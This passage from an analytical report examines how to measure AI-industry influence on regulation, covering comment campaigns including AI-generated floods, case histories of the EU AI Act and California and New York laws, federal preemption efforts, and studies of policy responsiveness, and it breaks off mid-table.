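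Businesses may have more influence because of who they are, or because they send comments that agencies can use. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. According to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, the regulated companies sent the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings. Kinnard (2026) examined comments from members of Congress on financial rules and found that the Securities and Exchange Commission was no more responsive to powerful members than to others, but responded more to better comments. This suggests that universities and civil society groups could influence AI rules if they consistently supplied more evidence than companies do.

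Kinnard measured responsiveness by whether the final rule cited a comment, but citation is a poor sign of influence. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covers 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In Tran and colleagues' summary, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. According to *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, in the Yale Law Journal, the Supreme Court has described answering comments as a procedural duty. An agency that expects a company to sue will therefore answer the company's arguments carefully, even if it accepts none of them. Counting citations would exaggerate the influence of the groups most able to go to court.

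*When Will They Listen*, a Mercatus Center study of rules with large economic effects, reports that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when commenters asked only for clearer wording, and significantly less often when commenters asked for a change of substance.

### Comparing what groups asked for with what they got

Researchers measure agreement between a comment and a rule in two main ways. Preference attainment measures how far the decision moved towards what a group wanted. In text comparison, researchers search the final rule for wording that was in the comment but not in the proposal.

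Suppose an agency proposes that AI developers report serious incidents within 3 days. A company asks for 15 days, counted "from the date the developer confirms the incident". The final rule allows 12 days and uses the company's phrase. The deadline moved by 9 of the 12 days the company wanted, so the company's preference attainment is 75%. Text comparison would detect the shared phrase.

The main flaw of both methods is that they ignore what the agency would have done without the comment. If its staff had already decided on 10 days because 3 was unworkable, the company gained only 2 of the 12 extra days it asked for, or 17%. If they had already decided on 12, it gained nothing but would still score 75%. The score also depends on how much the company asked for, so the same final rule would give it 25% if it had asked for 39 days in total. The borrowed phrase is better evidence that someone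 at the agency read the comment, although the agency and the company might both have copied it from an existing law.

Groups choose which issues to lobby on, and this distorts these scores, as it does estimates of lobbying in Congress. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord coded whether lobbying coalitions got what they asked for from agencies, and warns that groups may mobilise the public when they already expect to win.

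In *Who Gets Heeded*, Fan and Yao (2026) analysed 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rules, using AI models to identify each requirement and match comments to it. The EPA revised 69.0% of the requirements that five or more commenters addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. But some rules attract many comments and also change a lot for other reasons. To reduce this problem, Fan and Yao compared requirements within the same rule, and found a smaller association that could have been due to chance. Requirements with at least one supporter changed about as often as those with at least one opponent (68.3% and 62.3%).

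The 51.5% is a useful baseline because a group could get a change that often without doing anything. Only 168 of the 12,243 proposed requirements had five or more commenters, so these account for fewer than 2% of all revisions. Most revisions were to requirements that no comment addressed. Legal review, new data, private meetings or pressure from the White House may explain many of them.

Fan and Yao also found that automatic text comparison can be badly wrong. Their software scored how similar the proposed and final wording was, to separate editing from real changes. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, its agreement with human readers was 0.137, while the two human readers agreed with each other at 0.82. Similarity scores can miss real changes because changing "30 days" to "300 days" leaves a sentence almost identical. The method also affects how much rules seem to change.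 Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* matched requirements mainly by their grammatical structure, which can count a rewritten requirement as deleted. By Fan and Yao's count, about two-thirds survived unchanged or with light editing, although their software tended to label real changes as editing.

A better comparison would use drafts from just before and just after a group made its case. Simon Haeder and Susan Yackee came close to this by studying how rules changed during review at the White House's regulatory office. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, they found that rules changed more when interest groups lobbied the office more, and that the process tended to favour businesses that wanted weaker protections. However, lobbyists may have concentrated on rules that the White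 House already disliked, so the lobbying may not have caused the changes.

### Fake comments and inflated counts

Some campaigns try to influence officials through the number of comments they send instead of through arguments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, and received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's *Fake Comments* (2021) concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign against the rules, and its contractors submitted more than 8.5 million comments in the names of real people who had not agreed to it. The investigators found no evidence that the companies knew this. A college student submitted another 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules under invented names.

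The commission repealed the rules, but its chairman had announced that plan before the comments arrived, and his party had a majority. The fake comments therefore probably did not affect the decision. They also show that people could flood a docket without AI.

Until September 2026, a single comment could inflate the public comment count on regulations.gov. Anyone who attached a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a docket with 310 comments, which showed more than a million the next day. The press had reported 500,000 comments on a White House proposal about research grants, but the true number was just over 164,000.

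Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot* that US law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Mass campaigns seem to have little effect on federal rules. Prasad reports in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns* that the EPA gives some attention to campaigns aimed at it, but that agencies tend to focus on comments with data or analysis. Most campaigns are also small, with a median of 408 submissions. Public-interest groups run most of them, according to Judge-Lord, so a rule requiring agencies to ignore mass comments would hurt those groups more than industry.

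### Letters written by AI

AI can write thousands of letters that all differ, so the usual method of spotting a campaign by its repeated wording no longer works. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators would treat AI-written letters differently from human-written ones. They sent 32,000 emails on six issues to more than 7,000 state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Students wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the rest. Kreps and Kriner report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that response rates differed by only 2% overall and not at all on three of the issues.

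The experiment shows that a legislator's office would probably not filter out AI-written letters, and later models write much better than GPT-3 did. It doesn't show that the letters influenced anyone, because the researchers measured replies rather than votes, and an office may reply politely to every constituent.

Federal agencies may be harder to fool because they look for substance. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark, compares AI-written comments with real ones on 558 federal dockets. The models reproduced the style and framing of public comments far better than their substance. However, they did not have companies' private data, which a lobbyist could supply.

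A June 2025 vote in Southern California is the best candidate for a decision changed by the volume of comments. The region's air-quality agency had proposed fees on gas furnaces and water heaters to reduce smog. It received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, and the board rejected the rules. The Los Angeles Times article *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026) reports that when staff contacted a small sample of the senders, at least three said they had not written the messages and knew nothing about them. People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, since an agenda item usually draws fewer than half a dozen comments.

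Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". He had an obvious reason to say so. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* notes that his firm's clients include Sempra, the parent company of the gas utility SoCalGas. That does not show that Sempra paid for the campaign. Futurism points out that it is also unclear whether the AI drafted every message or only helped people who chose to write.

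The board faced pressure beyond the emails. LAist's *As SoCal air regulators try to phase out polluting appliances* describes SoCalGas employees and a business coalition urging local officials to oppose the rules, and a watchdog researcher called this one of the largest such efforts by the gas industry. The agency had already weakened the rules, and one board member who voted against them cited the cost to households. The emails may have decided the vote, but so may the lobbying. An investigator could compare each board member's statements about the rules before the emails began with their vote, and ask those who changed their minds why.

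*Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, describes similar complaints elsewhere, in which messages about clean-air rules in the San Francisco Bay Area and a gas pipeline in North Carolina were sent in residents' names without their knowledge. None of these cases establishes that the volume of messages changed a decision. If volume does change decisions, this is most likely at small boards, because they rarely hear from the public and have few staff to check who wrote to them.

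### AI that drafts the rules

Governments have also started to use AI to write the law. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft its regulations. Officials expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the work, according to *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026). The department's general counsel reportedly said that the rules only had to be "good enough". *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2026) reports that former officials warned that courts may overturn rules made this way.

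Using an AI model to draft rules would give the company that makes it a new way to influence regulation. The department regulates self-driving cars, including those of Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. If Google's Gemini tended to draft rules that favored Waymo, a hurried official might not notice. Nobody has reported such a slant. The department could check for one by giving the same drafting task to several companies' models and comparing the results.

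There is much less evidence that lobbyists use AI to draft bills or amendments. Lobbyists can give their text to a legislator's staff in private, and nobody has to disclose how it was written. Software that detects AI writing could help a little. The pilot study *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) applies it to official documents from two countries' governments. But these detectors make mistakes with paraphrased and translated text, and even a perfect detector could not show whether a lobbyist or a legislative aide had used the AI.

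AI drafting tools might reduce lobbyists' influence if Hall and Deardorff are right that this influence comes from helping friendly offices with their work. An office that can produce a decent first draft in minutes needs less of that help, although it would still depend on outsiders for facts that aren't public.

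## Interviews and case histories of AI laws

AI companies also approach lawmakers in meetings, phone calls and dinners that don't appear in public comment files. Interviews with people who witnessed these contacts, and news reports about them, help researchers identify the methods companies use. Researchers can also compare each change in a law's drafts with what companies had requested. This can sometimes show whether the methods worked, although there are usually several possible explanations for a change.

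### What seventeen interviews found

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including one group interview. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, four of which were in Europe. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways in which companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

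| Way of influencing policy | What it means | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, testimony | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping the research that officials rely on | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to technical experts or admired executives | 7 |
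| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, dinners, prestigious invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

The interviewees described how companies set the agenda. Companies told legislators that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. They also moved discussions onto technical points where they knew more than anyone else in the room, and offered their own voluntary safety policies as a model for the law.

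The counts show how many interviews raised a method, not how often companies use it or how well it works. The printed list may also have prompted some answers. Wei and his co-authors chose interviewees through searches, lists of experts and referrals, and approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Adding eight company employees, two of whom mentioned agenda-setting, would have lowered that method's share from 15 of 17 (88%) to 17 of 25 (68%). But company staff might have described private approaches that outsiders never see, so the omission could bias the counts either way.

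The interviews also took place a year and a half before the first AI super PAC network appeared, and only four of the experts thought donations were important at the time.

Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. They feared weak or absent rules far more than rules that shut out competitors, which only three discussed. One said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars. Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, agrees that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such barriers. He worries more that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies would press a regulator to protect their jobs from AI.

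The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Fifteen of the 17 interviews included preventing harm, but beyond that the experts disagreed.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024 for signs of agenda-setting in public. The large majority of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry. This is good evidence about who had the chance to frame the subject for senators, but weaker evidence that the witnesses changed anyone's mind, because the senators chose whom to invite.

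### A count of 249 instances in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and "elusion of law", which includes ignoring or misreading existing rules on privacy, copyright and competition. The arguments that appeared most often alongside these mechanisms were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that it is red tape (15%).

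The team drew 25 of the articles at random from a pool that its own members had collected because they seemed relevant to capture. It took the other 75 from 24,629 Reuters search results from periods around the EU's final negotiations on its AI Act and three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-collected articles (about 10) but in only 3% of the Reuters ones (about 2), so most of the evidence on lobbying came from articles that the researchers had found themselves. Reuters' coverage may understate lobbying, however, since private meetings with officials rarely make the news.

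The judgements were also hard to make consistently. Two members of the team read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. The final list is more careful as a result, but another team might well produce a different total.

An "instance" here is an attempt or a circumstance, such as a company exaggerating what its product can do. It need not have changed any official's decision, so the total is not a count of captured decisions. Birhane and her co-authors acknowledge that their results don't show whether these mechanisms caused any regulatory outcome. An author quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* likewise says the team can't draw a causal link, but thinks the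 findings hint at one.

Both studies found that companies work hard to influence how people talk about AI. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be, because Birhane's team had read Wei's study and both teams started from a list of mechanisms used in other industries.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act would have regulated AI according to its use, such as in hiring or policing, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. In spring 2022 France, which was then chairing the EU's Council of governments, proposed to bring such models under the law. OpenAI told officials that year that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, according to documents obtained by Time magazine. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to require every developer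 of a "foundation model" to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, fundamental rights and democracy.

By November 2023 France had changed its position. It joined Germany and Italy in proposing codes of conduct instead of binding rules, with no penalties at first. The final deal in December was a compromise. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. But only developers of the most capable models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must assess and reduce serious risks.

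The law clearly shifted towards the industry if the Parliament's text is the measure of the public interest, because a duty on every developer became a duty on a few, but it moved away from the industry compared with the three governments' proposal.

There is good evidence of industry lobbying. Two of Wei's interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, who then became involved with the French developer Mistral and lobbied for looser rules. French ministers also had their own reason to change course. Since their 2022 proposal, ChatGPT had appeared and Mistral had been founded, and they wanted a European company that could compete with American ones. Notes of what French officials planned before Mistral approached them could help to distinguish the effect of the lobbying from that of the ministers' own aims.

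The law left the details to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Birhane and her co-authors cite critics who say that successive drafts weakened the code until its protections for human rights became optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, and Meta refused.

In the same month more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in both the general-purpose rules and the rules for high-risk uses. The Commission said publicly there would be no pause. Four months later it proposed a pause for the high-risk rules, and the change took effect in July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The amendments delayed duties for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and duties for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2028. They also banned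 AI tools that make intimate images of people without their consent.

The companies got 16 of the 24 months of delay they wanted for uses such as hiring, and none for general-purpose models, whose duties had already started on time. The Commission had earlier refused a delay, so its change of mind is unusually well documented. However, the bodies writing the technical standards for high-risk systems had fallen behind schedule, and companies would have had to comply without them. Officials also faced pressure from Washington and a widespread fear that Europe was becoming uncompetitive. The delay would look more like capture if the EU postponed the duties again once the standards were ready.

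### California's vetoed bill and its successor

California's SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the most expensive models take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass-casualty attacks. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if he amended it. In August Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator, limited the state's power to sue before harm had occurred, and said publicly that he had accepted a number of Anthropic's suggestions. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

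This is about as clear as evidence of influence gets, because the request, the change and the legislator's explanation are all public. It is much less clear that the changes left the public worse off, because some academic critics wanted similar ones and the amendments may have made the bill easier to pass.

Both houses passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had opposed it, while Elon Musk had supported it. Newsom argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models, and smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Prominent Democrats in Congress and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also opposed it, so he could have vetoed it out of honest disagreement about its costs. He also had reason to worry that AI companies would leave the state, and Lindblom would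 expect that worry to affect him even if no company had lobbied.

Newsom then asked a group of experts, including Li, for recommendations. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53. The table compares the two California bills with New York's RAISE Act before and after its governor negotiated changes.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
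| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent disasters; be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Follow a safety plan; don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
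| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million in SB 1047 to $1 million in SB 53. An earlier draft of SB 53 also required outside audits, but Wiener removed that requirement shortly before the final vote.

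Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which required practices that it already followed. A former congressional staffer told Wei's team that large companies may want such laws because they cost them little and make competitors adopt the same practices. But SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it does little to keep out small rivals. It could still burden a large competitor that has been less careful, which may well be good for the public.

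Whether the move from SB 1047 to SB 53 was capture depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the legislature's vote for SB 1047, the industry helped to obtain a weaker law. Dickinson thinks AI-specific rules invite capture, and on that view the veto protected the public. The experts' report mostly recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which SB 53 provides. It also described independent checks favorably, and SB 53 lacks them. The missing audits are therefore better evidence of a harmful shift than the missing liability rules.

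OpenAI and Anthropic later backed California's 2026 legislation on independent checks, SB 813 and AB 1405. The 2025 version of SB 813 resembled Ball's proposal for private certifiers, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself in court. A company could support such a bill because it believes in outside scrutiny or because it wants the legal protection. A good test is whether the company still supports the bill after legislators remove the protection.

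### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the final version takes effect in January 2027. According to press reports, she had first proposed replacing the bill with a text copied largely from SB 53. The legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and gained a new state office to oversee developers, but they gave up the ban on releasing dangerous models and accepted a 90% cut in the maximum fine.

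The shift is easy to document if the baseline is the bill passed in June. Industry groups had lobbied Hochul to veto or weaken the bill, and Leading the Future had already made the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, the first target of its election spending. The threat to Bores can't have softened the text he wrote, but it might have affected other people in the negotiation.

Hochul had other reasons too. A law that matched California's would be easier for companies to follow, and days before she signed, President Trump had ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result while asking for a national law.

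New York also shows how influence over one state's law can affect another's. If companies helped to weaken California's law and Hochul then copied it for consistency, they benefited in New York without having to persuade her that the weaker version was better.

### The campaign to override state laws

Large technology companies wanted Congress to stop states from writing their own AI laws, and in May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of Trump's budget bill. Anthropic opposed the moratorium. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, and AI lobbying reached a record that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026).

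The vote is good evidence that money and a friendly president were not enough to save the moratorium. But the defeat was less decisive than the margin suggests, because senators had come close to a compromise. When it collapsed, even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, voted to remove it. Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties had campaigned against the moratorium, so the companies faced organised opponents with power of their own to protect.

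The campaign then moved to the executive branch, which can act without a vote in Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the later proposals, which have generally become narrower.

| Date | Proposal | State rules at risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Most laws specific to AI | Senate removed it |
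| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Laws the administration calls "onerous", through lawsuits and the loss of some broadband grants | In force |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Rules on how developers build models, for three years | Authors split it into separate bills |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting | Did not reach a vote before the election |
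| November 2026 | Rewritten FRONTIER Act | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Outline published, full text not yet released |

The federal bills would also impose duties. Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the draft Great American AI Act required audits twice a year and allowed fines of up to $1 million a day, far more than California or New York can impose. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group still said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the draft would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It also quotes Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman, who saw support for disclosure and outside audits among both large developers and safety advocates.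 Whether replacing state laws with federal duties harms the public depends partly on how strictly officials would enforce those duties.

Ideology is a serious alternative to lobbying as an explanation. The FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has a master's degree in AI and founded a video-game company. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) describes him as combining knowledge of the technology with his party's dislike of intervening in business. He needed little persuasion from lobbyists to see fifty sets of rules as a problem. But his party was divided. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators from 42 states, including the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

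Fear of falling behind China is another explanation, and officials who sincerely fear this would favour light rules without prompting from companies. Companies repeat the argument because it works, and Wei's interviewees counted this repetition as agenda-setting.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which the group assumed state laws would otherwise slow. The group's concern about conflicting laws is more reasonable than its estimate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which the group's head, Matt Schruers, pointed to laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting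 the personal data they need to do so. He said that small businesses suffer most from such conflicts.

Federal pressure may have changed state laws even though Congress has not overridden them. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. xAI and the Justice Department sued to block it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC as saying that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. The law moved in xAI's favor after the company sued, but some retreat was likely without the lawsuits, because Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original when he signed it and legislators had already postponed it once.

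In Utah the pressure came from the federal government. Fiefia's bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died. According to Keith, Fiefia says he withdrew it. The letter probably mattered, but it isn't known whether any company asked for it. If none did, this was federal influence over a state, not industry capture. Fiefia went on to beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, so he evidently kept his supporters despite the bill.

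Companies have also lost. The same trade group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic author, may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. Her version would let states keep any AI law stricter than the federal one. The industry sought nearly the opposite in 2025, and the election did more to bring about this version than any lobbying on either side.

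### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

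Two of the companies that signed the voluntary promise had publicly called for binding rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed mandatory outside testing in June, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules three weeks before the signing, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Trump had rejected such rules and promised never to "stifle" AI. If the two companies meant what they said, they got less regulation than they had asked for, and the promise was voluntary because of the president's views rather than because they wanted to avoid a binding law.

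They may not have meant all of it. Wei and his co-authors note that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. The six signatories also want different things, so a weak accord could have suited some and disappointed others.

The government also had bargaining power over the companies. When the administration lifted June's export controls on Anthropic, it reserved the right to reconsider. A company in that position might sign whatever the White House proposed.

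The accord would harm the public mainly if it displaced something better. That would be easier to argue if members of Congress cited the accord as a reason to drop the FRONTIER Act. The precedent is mildly encouraging, because the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers made at the Biden White House in 2023 did not prevent a later binding law, SB 53. Some of Wei's interviewees feared that such promises would set the agenda for regulation. To some extent they did, since SB 53 requires safety plans like the ones companies had started to publish.

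### Officials with money in the industry

Birhane and her co-authors reviewed 100 articles and found ten prominent cases of people moving between government and the AI industry. In four of them, two American and two British, officials owned a stake in a company while in office.

The most important American example is David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025), the New York Times counted at least 449 investments he had in companies with links to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest, and White House ethics waivers allowed him to work on these subjects. The December 2025 order against state AI laws required the Justice Department's task force to consult him about which laws to challenge.

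A second case concerns Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his decisions, according to a November account by Lau et al. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce Department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure.

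An official's financial stake establishes his own motive, but Carpenter and Moss's test requires action and intent by the industry. An official who favours his own investments without any approach from a company would be corrupt or careless, but not captured by the industry. Under Kaufmann's broader definition, the official could himself be the captor.

In both cases, it is hard to tell what caused the decision. Sacks had argued for light regulation for years, which may be why Trump appointed him. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied Trump personally for months before the administration allowed sales of the company's H200 chip to China in December 2025. Trump might have allowed the sales even if Lutnick's family had owned no Nvidia shares.

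Comparing an official's decisions could help show whether a financial interest affected them, if there were enough decisions to compare. Suppose a department approves 30 of 40 export applications from companies in which its head has an interest, and 24 of 40 similar applications from other companies. The approval rates are 75% and 60%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. A single decision, such as whether to allow the sale of a new chip, can't be tested this way, so investigators would need the messages and drafts that led up to it.

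## Measures of whether governments answer to the public

The history of any one law might not reveal capture that shifts many policies slightly or slowly weakens elections. Political scientists have tried to measure whole political systems by comparing policy with opinion polls, asking companies whether other companies buy laws, and asking experts to rate countries. Each method can detect some kinds of capture, but none was designed to detect capture by a single industry.

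### Comparing policy with opinion polls

The simplest measure is opinion–policy congruence, the share of government decisions that match what most people wanted. In older American studies, it was about two-thirds. Preference attainment instead compares decisions with what a lobby group asked for.

Policy can match the public's wishes on most issues even if the rich usually win when they disagree with the public. Suppose the public and the rich agree on 90 of 100 issues, and the government does what both want on all 90. If the rich win 7 of the other 10, policy matches the public's wishes 93% of the time. If they won all 10, the figure would still be 90%.

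To get past this problem, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), estimated how much each group's wishes mattered when the others' stayed the same. Gilens and his assistants had collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether Americans favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and those at the 90th percentile, who earned more than nine-tenths of the population. They also recorded which powerful interest groups took a side and whether the government adopted the change within four years.

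| Whose support varies | Chance of adoption when support is low | Chance of adoption when support is high |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income people | about 30% | about 30% |
| Affluent people (20% or 80% in favour) | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

On its own, middle-income support predicted policy well. Once the model also included affluent support and the positions of interest groups, the estimated effect of middle-income support fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while that of affluent support fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary people often get what they want, but mainly when richer people want it too, which they called "democracy by coincidence".

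They also found that policy change is hard to achieve in the American system, whoever wants it. Changes favoured by a narrow majority of the public passed about 30% of the time, and those favoured by 80% passed only about 43% of the time.

The "affluent" in this study were not very rich, with a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Gilens and Page argued that the views of wealthy people probably differ from those of average earners in the same direction as the affluent's, but by more, so the study would understate the influence of the wealthy. They cited a survey in which the views of the top 2% of earners were much closer to those of the top 10% than to those of average earners, but it covered only 13 questions.

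### What critics found in the same data

The two income groups were on opposite sides of only 185 of the 1,779 questions. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) found that middle-income people got their way on 47% of those. The political scientists Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien made a similar argument, which Branham presented to a conference of pollsters, according to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*. This is good evidence against the popular version of the finding, in which the rich nearly always win.

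It is weaker evidence that the two groups had equal influence. The government adopted only 588 of the 1,779 changes, or 33%, so whoever preferred to keep things as they were had a large advantage. Bashir notes that when the groups disagreed, this was more often the middle. Suppose, with invented figures, that middle-income people opposed the change in 105 of the 185 cases and supported it in 80. If nobody's opinion mattered, they should have won

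105 × 0.67 + 80 × 0.33 ≈ 97 cases.

The rich won about 87 cases. On these assumptions they did somewhat better than chance, though luck alone would usually move the result by about six cases in either direction. Some cases also overlap. For example, at least nine questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement counted as separate wins for the rich.

Bashir also argued that the statistical method was unreliable because the two groups' opinions were so similar. He simulated a world in which middle-income people had more than half as much influence as the affluent, and the method still estimated their influence as essentially zero in over 20% of trials. Gilens reran the code and found that Bashir had kept only the 5% or so of simulated datasets whose simple correlations resembled the real ones. These were mostly datasets in which middle-income people, by chance, appeared to have little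 influence. Bashir had also converted the simulated outcomes to yes or no in a way that shrank all the effects. Without these two steps, fewer than 1% of trials gave a near-zero result. Gilens was right about the simulation, but this doesn't affect the count of the 185 disagreements.

The most serious criticism came a decade later, in Peter Enns's *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness* (2026). It showed that using only policies on which support among rich and poor people differs by more than 10 percentage points, as Gilens's earlier work had done, can make a group look powerless when it isn't.

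In the table's invented figures, some policies have more support among the rich and others have more support among the poor. The government adopts the first group more often, but within each group, 20 extra points of support among the poor always raise the chance of adoption by 10 points.

| Support among the poor | Adopted, if the rich are keener | Adopted, if the poor are keener | Adopted, all policies |
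|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | (none) | 35% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% | 35% |
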